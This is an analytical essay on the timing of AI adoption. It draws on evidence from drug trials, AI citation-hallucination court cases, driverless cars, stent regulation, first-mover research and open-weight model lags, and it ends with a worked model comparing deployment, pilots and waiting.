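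Organisations that adopt AI often have less evidence about a failure than an accident investigator does. An insurer that uses a model over the internet can't inspect the model's parameters or training data. When the system wrongly rejects a claim, the insurer may be unable to tell whether the fault lies in the model, in the instructions it gave the model or in the documents it supplied. Another insurer reading about the case would know even less, unless a regulator or industry body had investigated.

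### Does the failure apply elsewhere?

The best evidence on whether companies treat a rival's failure as relevant to themselves comes from drug development. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works. Krieger compared projects before and after a competitor dropped a related drug, using other projects at a similar stage to account for the usual pattern of cancellations. This method avoids the running totals that Bennett and Snyder criticise.

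| What the failed drug shared with the company's own project | Effect on the rate at which companies stopped their projects |
|---|---|
| Same technology and same disease market | More than doubled |
| Same technology, different market | Rose by 18% |
| Different technology, same market | No effect on average |

A competitor's failure improves a drug's sales prospects, but if the competitor used the same technology, it also suggests that the drug is less likely to work. The bad news influenced companies more. By a rough calculation, they redirected more than $2 billion of research money in response to it, and projects would have spent 1,683 more quarters in phase II trials if they had ignored it. Companies responded less to news of every kind when their projects were in the final stage of trials.

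Two drugs based on the same idea might also fail at the same time without either company learning from the other, but Krieger's checks suggest that this does not explain the results. The results don't show whether the companies were right to stop, and some may have given up on drugs that would have worked.

Drug companies had little reason to wait for one another, because patents and long trials made development a race. They learned from competitors while running their own trials. An insurer could likewise run a small pilot while it watches others, so the chance to learn from other people's failures isn't by itself a reason to postpone everything.

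For an adopter of AI, the closest equivalent to a drug with the same technology and market is another company using the same model for the same task. If adopters reason as drug companies do, they will largely ignore failures of a different model, which could be a mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random wrong guesses would match a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Multiple-choice questions differ greatly from insurance claims, but a failure in one company's model is probably some evidence about other companies' models.

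A model's successor may share its faults too, but it is hard to predict to what extent. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early versions of GPT-4o invented far fewer citations than the GPT-3.5 models had, but GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a statistically significant step back. Developers have since released several newer models, so this figure is weak evidence about today's systems. Still, an organisation can't assume that a new version has fixed an old fault, or that a fault will stay fixed.

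Specialised products can have the same problem. Legal research tools that look up real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Those rates cover false or unsupported answers in general, so they aren't comparable with the share of citations that ChatGPT invented.

Organisations can also ignore a warning about the same equipment. British Airways recommended a change to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, but Air France had not made it when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000. The change might not have prevented the crash, which investigators traced to a strip of metal on the runway.

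### Invented citations after *Mata v. Avianca*

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Newspapers around the world reported it. The cause was easy to understand, and the lesson, to check every citation, applied to anyone using a chatbot for legal work. The conditions for learning from someone else's failure seemed about as good as they ever get. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Willison (2025) recalled expecting the story to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, and called that expectation naive.

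By late November 2026, Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of this year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The latest figures may still rise, because some cases are added late. An April 2026 copy of the database listed 1,352 cases. It has gained 982 since then, but only 928 cases date from the second quarter or later, so at least 54 of the additions are older cases, and more will probably follow. Courts also take time to rule, so a decline in decisions reflects filings from some months earlier.

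Growing use could explain much of the rise before this year. If twice as many people draft legal documents with AI and are just as careless as before, the number of cases doubles even though nobody has become worse at learning. Use is still growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Fewer cases despite more use would mean the failure rate has dropped quite sharply.

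Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, so it doesn't show that lawyers learned from *Mata*. On that view, a law firm that waited until 2026 gained mainly because developers had improved the product, which would have helped even a firm that had never heard of the case.

Many of the people involved had probably never heard of the earlier failures. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected British cases as involving people without a lawyer, and only 18% as involving lawyers or law firms. Someone who goes to court once in their life has little reason to follow legal news, so a failure can be well known within the profession without reaching most of the people likely to repeat it.

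Some lawyers did not learn even from their own mistakes. In June 2026, Masnick of the news site Techdirt reported that lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had cited fake cases and then filed a corrected brief containing more fake cases.

However, the database doesn't show what share of lawyers learned, because a lawyer who read about *Mata* and has checked every citation since will never appear in it. This is the reverse of Denrell's problem, because here the successes are missing. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered, and the US federal courts alone had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025. But the database covers only decisions in which a court noticed and discussed the problem, so it misses fake citations that nobody checked.

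The failure may also be becoming harder to see. Liu and colleagues tested how well an AI agent built on GPT-5 could find errors in legal briefs. It caught every citation to a case that didn't exist, but only 84% of citations to real cases that didn't support the argument. It caught 18% of wrong page references, mostly because free databases lack the official page numbers. As tools remove the obvious errors, a larger share of the remaining errors will be kinds that courts are less likely to notice.

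### Why q can be low when failures are common

The insurer's earlier estimate of q multiplied the chance of hearing about a failure by the chance that the failure also applied to the insurer's own system. A third factor belongs between these two, the chance that someone finds the cause in time. The insurer has to estimate each chance assuming that the conditions before it are met.

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose ten other insurers suffer the same failure during the year, and each has a 20% chance of becoming public. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the chances of diagnosis and of relevance are both 60%, then

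q = 0.89 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.32.

This is well below 0.50, the break-even in the worked example with 20 of lost profit. So the insurer should deploy now, even though ten others will fail and it will almost certainly hear about at least one of those failures.

| Failures at other insurers | Chance that at least one becomes public | q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.07 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.32 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 0.36 |

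If the failures share a cause, more of them can't raise q above 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because the insurer can learn from them only if that cause is diagnosed and relevant to it. If the ten failures had unrelated causes, each with its own chance of being diagnosed and relevant, q would be 0.53 and waiting would be only just worthwhile. Real cases probably fall between these two.

With ten failures of the same kind, raising the chance of diagnosis from 60% to 90% would increase q from 0.32 to 0.48. Adding forty more failures instead would increase it only to 0.36. An insurer deciding whether to wait should therefore consider who will investigate the failures as well as how many are likely.

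## What is lost while a technology is held back?

The lost profit of 20 in the worked example was the insurer's alone. When a useful technology arrives late, the people it would have helped also lose, and researchers have tried to measure their losses for driverless cars and medical devices.

### How safe should a driverless car be before it goes on sale?

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

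*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates road deaths for each year, with and without driverless cars. The user chooses how fast travel grows, how much ordinary cars improve, when driverless cars arrive and how quickly they spread. The user also chooses how much extra driving driverless cars cause, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. The model does not forecast any of these inputs.

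They ran 500 scenarios, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them in detail.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% better than human drivers | About 90% better |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
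| US lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early introduction saved more lives in every scenario in the long run, and in most scenarios in the short run.

Suppose that without the cars, US road deaths would stay at 37,000 a year, about the 2016 level, and that the cars' safety and share of miles both rise linearly. A rough calculation then gives about 780,000 lives saved by 2070 with early introduction and about 400,000 with late introduction. RAND's totals are higher, partly because it assumes that travel grows, but the ratio is almost the same. Only about 7% of the lives saved by early introduction are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. Most of the benefit comes decades later, because early introduction makes good cars common sooner.

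Kalra and Groves assume that self-driving cars improve faster when more people use them, because the software learns from driving on more roads and in more kinds of weather. Suppose instead that developers could make the cars 90% safer by 2025 without selling any. If these better cars then took 30 years instead of 40 to account for 80% of miles driven, a rough calculation gives the same number of lives saved whether sales start in 2020 or 2025. Kalra and Groves accept that waiting could save about as many lives under such conditions, but they consider those conditions implausible.

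The model also treats the cars' safety as known. The option to wait is valuable mainly because a car that seems 10% safer might really be more dangerous, and RAND acknowledges that nobody has an accepted method for telling the difference before wide use. The study therefore estimates the cost of delay and leaves out what people might learn from it. (Kalra's spouse was president of a driverless vehicle company at the time. RAND says that this had no influence on the work.)

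### Waymo's record so far

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its early results looked much better than a 10% improvement. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles, and Waymo calculated that its cars had been in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

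The company made these comparisons itself, but an independent one also found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. For all crashes counted, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

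All of these comparisons have gaps. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways and does not adjust for the time of day, and the cities where Waymo operates get hardly any snow. The human average includes drunk and tired drivers, so a careful driver would gain less from switching. Deaths, which Kalra and Groves count, are also too rare to compare precisely, since the average US rate would produce only about three over 271 million miles.

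Still, Waymo's record weakens one of RAND's assumptions, because its cars became much safer than human drivers without widespread use. All of their driverless miles add up to less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. The cars did need to drive on real roads, so Waymo's experience is closer to the small trials that Gans recommends than to laboratory study.

The same record makes further delay more harmful, because each mile now prevents more crashes. When its cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days. Stopping a fleet of that size for a year would allow about 46 such crashes, and stopping one ten times as large would allow about 460 if the cars were equally safe. If a pause in the early years also postponed later growth, most of the crashes it allowed would happen after it ended, because the fleet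 would still be small during the pause.

### A collision and a loss of trust

Kalra and Groves left public reaction out of their calculations, though Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry. The clearest test of that warning so far came on 2 October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The taxi also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

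Cruise met state officials the next day. According to the California DMV (2023), which licensed the cars, the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that staff had played, or tried to play, the full video, but that a poor internet connection probably interfered. It agreed that they had failed to point out the dragging. On 24 October the state suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits. The reasons in the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) include both the cars' performance and misrepresentation of safety information.

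After one of its robotaxis hit a pedestrian, Cruise stopped operating them nationwide and its chief executive left. It had planned to operate in more than a dozen cities, as Axios reported in *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis, in which it had invested more than $10 billion, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). GM (2024) blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the collision may not have been the main reason.

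The backlash did not stop the industry, and Waymo began operating in Austin the following year. Suppose, though, that early introduction might lead to a crash and a backlash that kept driverless cars off the road until 2070, with no lives saved. On RAND's totals, early introduction would still save more lives on average than waiting unless the chance of this was above 47%. A backlash that stopped the cars only until 2040 would leave the country roughly where the late policy would have left it anyway.

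A better average safety record does not guarantee public acceptance, however. Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that reducing total harm is only the starting point. Kalra and Groves did not recommend the 10% standard outright. Their report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017), suggests that a middle ground may save the most lives.

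### How much testing is worth the wait?

The RAND study had to assume how fast cars would improve. Coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed artery, allow a more direct measurement because Europe approves them with less testing than the United States does. Both check safety, but the US regulator also requires proof that a stent works well, usually from a large randomised trial.

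In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) studied monthly data on stent prices and use in nearly 800 hospitals from 2004 to 2013. On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier.

Some of the stents already on sale in Europe were still going through trials for American approval. European doctors' use of these stents increased and became steadier over time, as one would expect if they were learning from the trials. Use of the other stents showed neither pattern, although doctors were about equally unsure of their quality at first. Doctors apparently learned almost nothing from using stents, probably because nobody systematically recorded which patients did well with which stent.

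Grennan and Town then estimated how much each month of trials teaches. If σ is the remaining uncertainty about a stent's quality and T is the number of months of testing beyond the European requirement, then

1/σ² = 10.4 + 18.8 + 1.6T.

Every month of testing keeps a new stent from patients for another month and costs its maker about $1.6 million, which may lead the maker to abandon it. Testing also reduces doctors' uncertainty about the stent's quality. Given what doctors know before any testing and the results of the European tests, the standard deviation of their quality estimate is 0.19. A first extra year of testing lowers it by about 0.04, and a second by about 0.02. Doctors tend to pick stents that look better than they are, and the average loss from this falls from $560 per stent with no extra testing to $348 after one extra year and $252 after two.

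Grennan and Town find that the total benefit of stents to patients and manufacturers is greatest with 16 to 17 months of testing beyond the European requirement. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from this optimum. When they count what Europe learned from American trials, the best amount of extra testing for Europe drops to between 6 and 13 months, and the gain from it drops from about 4–6% to 1–3%. Europe was free-riding on the extra American testing, without which its benefit from stents would have been 6.4% lower.

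The best length of testing depends on which treatments patients can use while they wait. If no stents had already been on the market, the best choice would have been only seven or eight extra months of testing, because patients would have had a worse alternative in the meantime. It also depends on how much there is to learn: with half as much initial uncertainty about quality, the best choice would have been at most one extra month.

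Better records of ordinary use could make much of the delay unnecessary. If doctors learned as much about stents from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost, Europe would need no testing before approval beyond a basic safety check, and the total benefit would rise by 15% to 18%. RAND's argument that use brings improvement also depends on good records. The stent figures can't be applied directly to AI, or even to other medical devices. They also cover only testing beyond the basic safety check, so they don't justify skipping that check.

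### The drug lag

The debate over stents resembles an older one about medicines. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, the US Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that the law had made patients considerably worse off, because it reduced the number of new drugs that reached them and delayed the rest. Critics of the regulator called this delay the "drug lag".

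The main counterargument is that strict review also creates demand. Doctors and patients use a new product more readily if they trust the tests behind it, and the larger market attracts companies. Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, credits this argument to Carpenter and colleagues (2010) and adds that the value of intensive review is less clear for lower-risk or mature technologies.

Grennan and Town's estimates support the reply, at least for stents. With no testing, only 12.5% of patients examined for narrowed arteries would receive a stent, compared with 24% under European testing and 29% with 18 more months of trials. These figures hold prices and the range of stents fixed, so they measure how testing affects trust but leave out the effect of keeping products off the market. They do not show that Peltzman was wrong about 1960s drugs, which were different products in a different market.

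### Who bears the cost of delay?

People harmed by a failure can usually be identified, as the pedestrian in San Francisco was. When a human driver kills someone in a crash that a driverless car would have avoided, it is counted as an ordinary road death, and the family has no reason to blame the delay. Regulators and companies therefore hear much more about failures than about delays. Groves suggested that people may also be less tolerant of machines' mistakes than of other people's.

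The insurer's customers could be divided in the same way. Suppose a year's delay costs some customers 10 because their claims take longer to settle, and a hidden failure would cost others 40 in wrongly rejected claims. Adding these amounts to the insurer's own losses changes the value of q above which waiting is worthwhile.

| Losses counted | Break-even q |
|---|---|
| The insurer's own | 0.50 |
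| The insurer's, plus customers' losses from delay | 0.73 |
| The insurer's, plus customers' losses from a failure | 0.38 |
| All of them | 0.57 |

If q is 0.45, an insurer that hears only from customers who fear wrongly rejected claims will wait, even though deploying now would be better for its customers and shareholders taken together.

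## Do companies that enter a market later do better?

In the worked example, a year's delay cost the insurer 20 in profit. The true cost could be much higher if early entrants keep the customers they win, or lower if a late entrant can copy what works and sell it immediately. A firm has a second-mover advantage when it would earn more by entering after a pioneer than by being the pioneer. Researchers have mostly looked for this advantage in consumer and industrial goods, but they can now also study AI developers, whose market changes much faster.

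### What each side gains

Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) identified three ways a pioneer can benefit. It may build a technical lead through patents or experience, it may secure scarce inputs before anyone else wants them, and its customers may face switching costs, such as retraining staff. An AI developer also gets data from its users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead of open-weight developers by training directly on user feedback.

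Later entrants can free-ride on the pioneer's research and on the money it spent teaching buyers what the product is for. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, cite studies by Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65% of the pioneer's costs and that they duplicated 60% of these innovations within four years.

A follower can also see what the pioneer got wrong. Maxwell House created the market for freeze-dried coffee with its Maxim brand, but Nestlé positioned Taster's Choice better and overtook Maxim (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998, *Late Mover Advantage*). Early entrants have a head start in gathering resources, but Lieberman and Montgomery (1998) point out in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* that they may acquire the wrong ones, because nobody yet knows what the market will need.

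### Why rivals may rush, or all hold back

A pioneer with an advantage may still earn no more than a follower. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed why in a 1985 model, which Hoppe (2002) summarises in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*. Two firms can adopt a technology whose cost falls over time, and the first to adopt earns more until the other adopts it too. If both could commit to a date in advance, the first adopter would make the higher profit. Without commitment, each tries to adopt before the other, as described earlier, so the first adoption happens sooner and at a higher cost, until going first is no more profitable than going second. A study could therefore find equal profits for pioneers and followers even in a market where adopting first brought a large advantage.

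Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in 1987 that the race to invent can turn into a waiting game if the firm that loses can imitate the invention or buy a licence cheaply. In a separate model in 2000, Hoppe assumed that firms are uncertain whether a new technology is any good, and found that the second firm to adopt it can earn the higher profit.

Rivals may also delay together when only one of them can win. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, models two firms competing for one patent, whose value keeps rising and falling. Suppose a research project costs K and then has a 20% chance per year, h, of winning the patent. The interest rate, r, is 4%, and the patent's value has no upward or downward trend. A firm with no rivals should start when the patent is worth

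b/(b − 1) × (r + h)/h × K,

where b comes from the same formula as in Pindyck's hurdle. At 20% volatility b is 2, so the firm starts at 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 times the project's cost. Working through the model with two firms gives very different answers.

| Volatility of the patent's value | Lone firm starts at | Two rivals start at |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 × cost | 1.3 × cost and 2.9 × cost |
| 50% | 5.9 × cost | 10.8 × cost, both together |

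At 20% volatility, the firms race. The first firm starts at 1.3, barely above its break-even point of 1.2, so competition removes nearly all of the option value of waiting.

At 50% volatility, the two firms can do better by holding back. Once one firm starts, the other can't safely wait, because the first may soon win the patent. It would join as soon as the patent was worth 4.5 times the cost. A lone firm would start at 5.9 times the cost, but a firm with a rival would get no head start by doing so. Starting before 4.5 would give up too much of the value of waiting. In the equilibrium that is best for both, they wait until the patent is worth 10.8 times the cost. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone starts the sprint.

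### Counting the pioneers that failed

Early studies found that pioneers had a large advantage. Many of these studies used PIMS, a database of business results in which pioneers had an average market share of 29%. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, criticized this figure because the database contained only surviving businesses and relied on firms to describe themselves. Some 52% of the firms said they were pioneers.

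Golder and Tellis instead searched old books and periodicals for the first firm to sell each kind of product. They also identified the early leader, meaning the firm with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly. Their main results cover 36 product categories, from cameras to personal computers.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
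| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

Early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War.

Including failures accounts for about half of the difference from PIMS. The 19 pioneers that survived had an average market share of 19%, and counting the other 17 as zero brings the average down to 10%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from successful firms that wrongly remembered themselves as pioneers.

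Lieberman and Montgomery object to how Golder and Tellis defined some markets. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant to copying machines, because about 30 manufacturers already sold them in 1959. Lieberman and Montgomery consider Xerox the pioneer of plain-paper copying, which is right if plain-paper copying counts as a separate market. Golder and Tellis had anticipated this objection. If researchers can divide markets finely enough, every leader becomes the pioneer of its own subcategory, and no evidence could count against the claim that pioneers have an advantage.

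A more serious weakness of the comparison with early leaders is that Golder and Tellis picked these firms because they were already winning, so their low failure rate is weak evidence about a typical late entrant's prospects. The pioneer and the early leader together hold 38% of an average market. If ten other firms had also entered at some point, they would average about 6% each, less than the pioneer. The study is good evidence that pioneers often fail, but much weaker evidence that a firm improves its chances by waiting.

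### Market share and profit

Most of this research measures market share because it is easier to observe than profit. In *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?*, Boulding and Christen (2003) found that pioneers sold more than later entrants but also had higher costs. Pioneers were more profitable for the first 12 to 14 years, after which their higher costs left them less profitable than later entrants.

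At a discount rate of 10%, the first 13 years of a steady income make up 71% of its present value. A pioneer that leads for 13 years and then falls behind would therefore end up worse off overall only if its yearly disadvantage were more than about two and a half times its earlier yearly advantage. Patent protection, a strong market position and customers who learn little about rival products helped some pioneers stay ahead.

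Cause and effect are hard to separate in all of these studies. A skilled firm may enter early because it is skilled, and might have done well whenever it entered. Boulding and Christen found strong support for treating the date of entry as a choice that depends on the firm's circumstances.

Fast technical progress tends to work against pioneers. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often in categories where later technology was much better. They also did worse where buyers cared most about quality, and better where buyers wanted variety. Lieberman and Montgomery likewise expect later entrants to leapfrog a pioneer easily when products improve quickly and customers agree on which is best. These conditions describe AI models fairly well, at least for tasks such as coding where buyers can check the results.

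### How long does a lead in AI last?

Open-weight models give one measure of how fast followers catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from a progress index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
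|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

These figures measure each follower's gap at its smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, simply because 29 days had passed. Epoch AI, a research institute with its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

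The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, so public scores probably make followers look closer than they are. Leading companies may also have had stronger models internally well before they released them, which would make the true gap longer still.

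The lead also moves between closed developers. In a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's models were the ones for open models to match until late 2024. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that by 23 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's main index with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each had 53. Six weeks later, another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, led the index that Raschka used.

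Programmers appear to be able to switch between these models easily. Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cost half as much as Opus 5.5, using an existing command that works with any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. A company such as an insurer would find it harder to switch if it had built its staff training, security checks and customer records around one model.

Anthropic released its first Claude chatbot in March 2023, about four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and has since overtaken OpenAI on both indices. This doesn't show that entering later helped it, because former OpenAI employees founded the company and brought their experience with them.

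### Google and Apple

Google is hard to classify as either a pioneer or a follower. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. In 2021 it demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA but did not open it to the public. In Golder and Tellis's terms, Google was an inventor that let another firm become the market pioneer.

Google's caution did not prevent an embarrassing mistake. After ChatGPT's success, Google hurried to announce its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day, though investors may have been reacting as much to the competitive threat as to the error.

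Waiting set Google back technically, but only temporarily. She Zongming (2026), in the Chinese-language article *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes Google as a company people thought had fallen behind, until Gemini 4 Argon brought it back into contention. But Google had its own chips, research staff and billions of existing users, and a smaller firm that waited as long might never have recovered. Benchmark scores can't show how many customers Google would have won if it had launched LaMDA in 2021.

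Apple waited longer. It announced a set of AI features in June 2024, postponed the main improvements to Siri in March 2025, and in January 2026 announced that it would base its models on Google's Gemini. In this respect Apple behaved more like an adopter than a frontier developer. It avoided much of the expense of competing at the frontier, but came to depend on a rival for an important part of its products. Apple was able to wait because it already had the phones and the customers. Lieberman and Montgomery likewise argue that established firms can often let others explore a new market and then use their own distribution to expand quickly.

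### Copying the ability without the lesson

Distillation gives AI developers an unusually cheap way to imitate one another. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. It gets good answers without paying experts to write them or finding them by trial and error.

As a rough illustration of the possible savings, suppose a developer wants a million worked solutions, each 2,000 tokens long (a token is a short word or part of one). At $20 per million output tokens, the price Willison's comparison implies for Opus 5.5, the solutions would cost about $40,000. Paying experts $50 for each one would cost $50 million. The developer would still pay for chips, engineers and its own training runs, so its total costs would fall by a much smaller proportion.

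How much distillation explains is disputed. US security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI have all taken action against Chinese developers over it. Moonshot replied that Kimi K3 improved mainly because of changes Moonshot had made to the model's design. One argument for this is that Moonshot improved its model again, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is fairly weak evidence, since Moonshot could have used answers it collected earlier or got around the defences. But distillation can't easily explain new designs, because a model's answers don't reveal how it is designed.

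A follower that copies an ability in this way may not learn what the pioneer learned about its dangers. It can't tell from the finished model's answers which earlier versions behaved badly, how the pioneer noticed, or what it changed. The follower can reproduce good answers without knowing why they are good, but it usually can't avoid a failure without knowing the cause. Training on the answers also doesn't copy safeguards that sit outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

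Fast imitation makes this worse. Suppose a hidden failure takes a year on average to surface, with a constant hazard rate. A follower 93 days behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was in early December, would have a 22% chance of seeing the pioneer's failure before matching the pioneer's model. At 177 days, Amazon Ergo's gap at that time, the chance would be 38%. These are upper limits on the chance of learning from the failure in time, because someone must also report it and find its cause.

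## Should an organisation adopt AI now, run a pilot or wait?

An adopter only has to decide when to buy a model, not match the best one, but the models keep improving while it decides. The worked example assumed that the insurer could buy the same system this year or next and had to either deploy it fully or wait. In practice, an insurer can expect a better system next year and can run a small pilot in the meantime. Tewari models full deployment, a pilot and waiting together.

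### Three choices while models improve

In the model, a firm that uses AI for a year earns a surplus of A × k × m. A is the importance of the task to the firm. Capability, k, is how well the firm can use AI, which depends on things like its data and its staff's experience. The frontier, m, is how good the available AI is. Full deployment has a sunk cost, I.

The model covers two years. A firm that deploys now earns a surplus in both years and adds d to its capability, but its system captures only a share, ρ, of any later progress, because capturing the rest would require rebuilding the system. A firm that waits sees next year's frontier and deploys then if it is profitable. A firm that runs a pilot pays a smaller cost, p, and earns nothing this year, but adds ℓ to its capability before deciding next year whether to deploy.

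In this example, A, k and m all start at 1, and I is 1.5. The discount factor is 0.9, and next year's frontier is equally likely to be 1 or 3. A pilot costs 0.1 and adds 0.3 to capability. Deployment adds 0.1 and captures 30% of later progress.

Deploying now loses 0.5 in the first year (1 − 1.5). In the second year the frontier is 2 on average, but the installed system performs as if it were 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3. Deploying is worth

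−0.5 + 0.9 × 1.1 × 1.3 = 0.79.

A firm that waits will stay out if the frontier is still 1, since it would be paying 1.5 for a surplus of 1. If the frontier reaches 3, it gains 1.5. Waiting is worth

0.9 × 0.5 × (3 − 1.5) = 0.68.

After a pilot, the firm has a capability of 1.3. It still stays out if the frontier is 1, but earns 3.9 if the frontier reaches 3. The pilot is worth

−0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × (3.9 − 1.5) = 0.98.

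The pilot is the best choice because the firm learns from it. If the firm learned nothing, the pilot would be worth 0.1 less than waiting. Deployment becomes worth more than the pilot once the installed system captures more than about half of later progress, perhaps because the firm can swap in a new model without rebuilding the software around it. Tewari assumes this flexibility costs nothing. On these figures, a design that captured 60% of later progress instead of 30% would make deployment worth 1.08, so deployment would be the best choice only if that design cost less than about 0.10 extra.

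### Why faster progress can favour delay

The table changes only next year's frontier.

| Next year's frontier | Deploy | Pilot | Wait | Captured share above which deploying is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for certain | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 2 or 4 | 1.08 | 2.06 | 1.35 | 0.79 |

The first two rows have the same average frontier. Uncertainty makes no difference to the early deployer, which is committed whether the outcome is good or bad, but it helps the other two, which can stay out if progress is poor.

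In the last row, the frontier is one unit higher in every scenario. Every choice becomes more valuable, but deploying gains only 0.30 because the installed system captures less than a third of the extra progress. Waiting gains 0.68, which makes it more valuable than deploying. Becoming more optimistic about AI can therefore lead a firm to delay installing it.

This result depends partly on the model's assumption that an early deployer can't scrap its system and pay another 1.5 for a new one. If it could, it would do so when the frontier reached 4, and deploying would be worth 1.45, which is more than waiting but still much less than the pilot.

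The pilot's lead also depends on how much an organisation learns from it compared with full deployment. The example assumes three times as much, and Tewari's own illustration assumes twice as much. Staff on a pilot may have more time to study what goes wrong, but full use exposes the system to more of the cases that matter. If the pilot and full deployment each added 0.3 to capability, deploying would be worth 1.02 when the frontier is 1 or 3, slightly more than the pilot.

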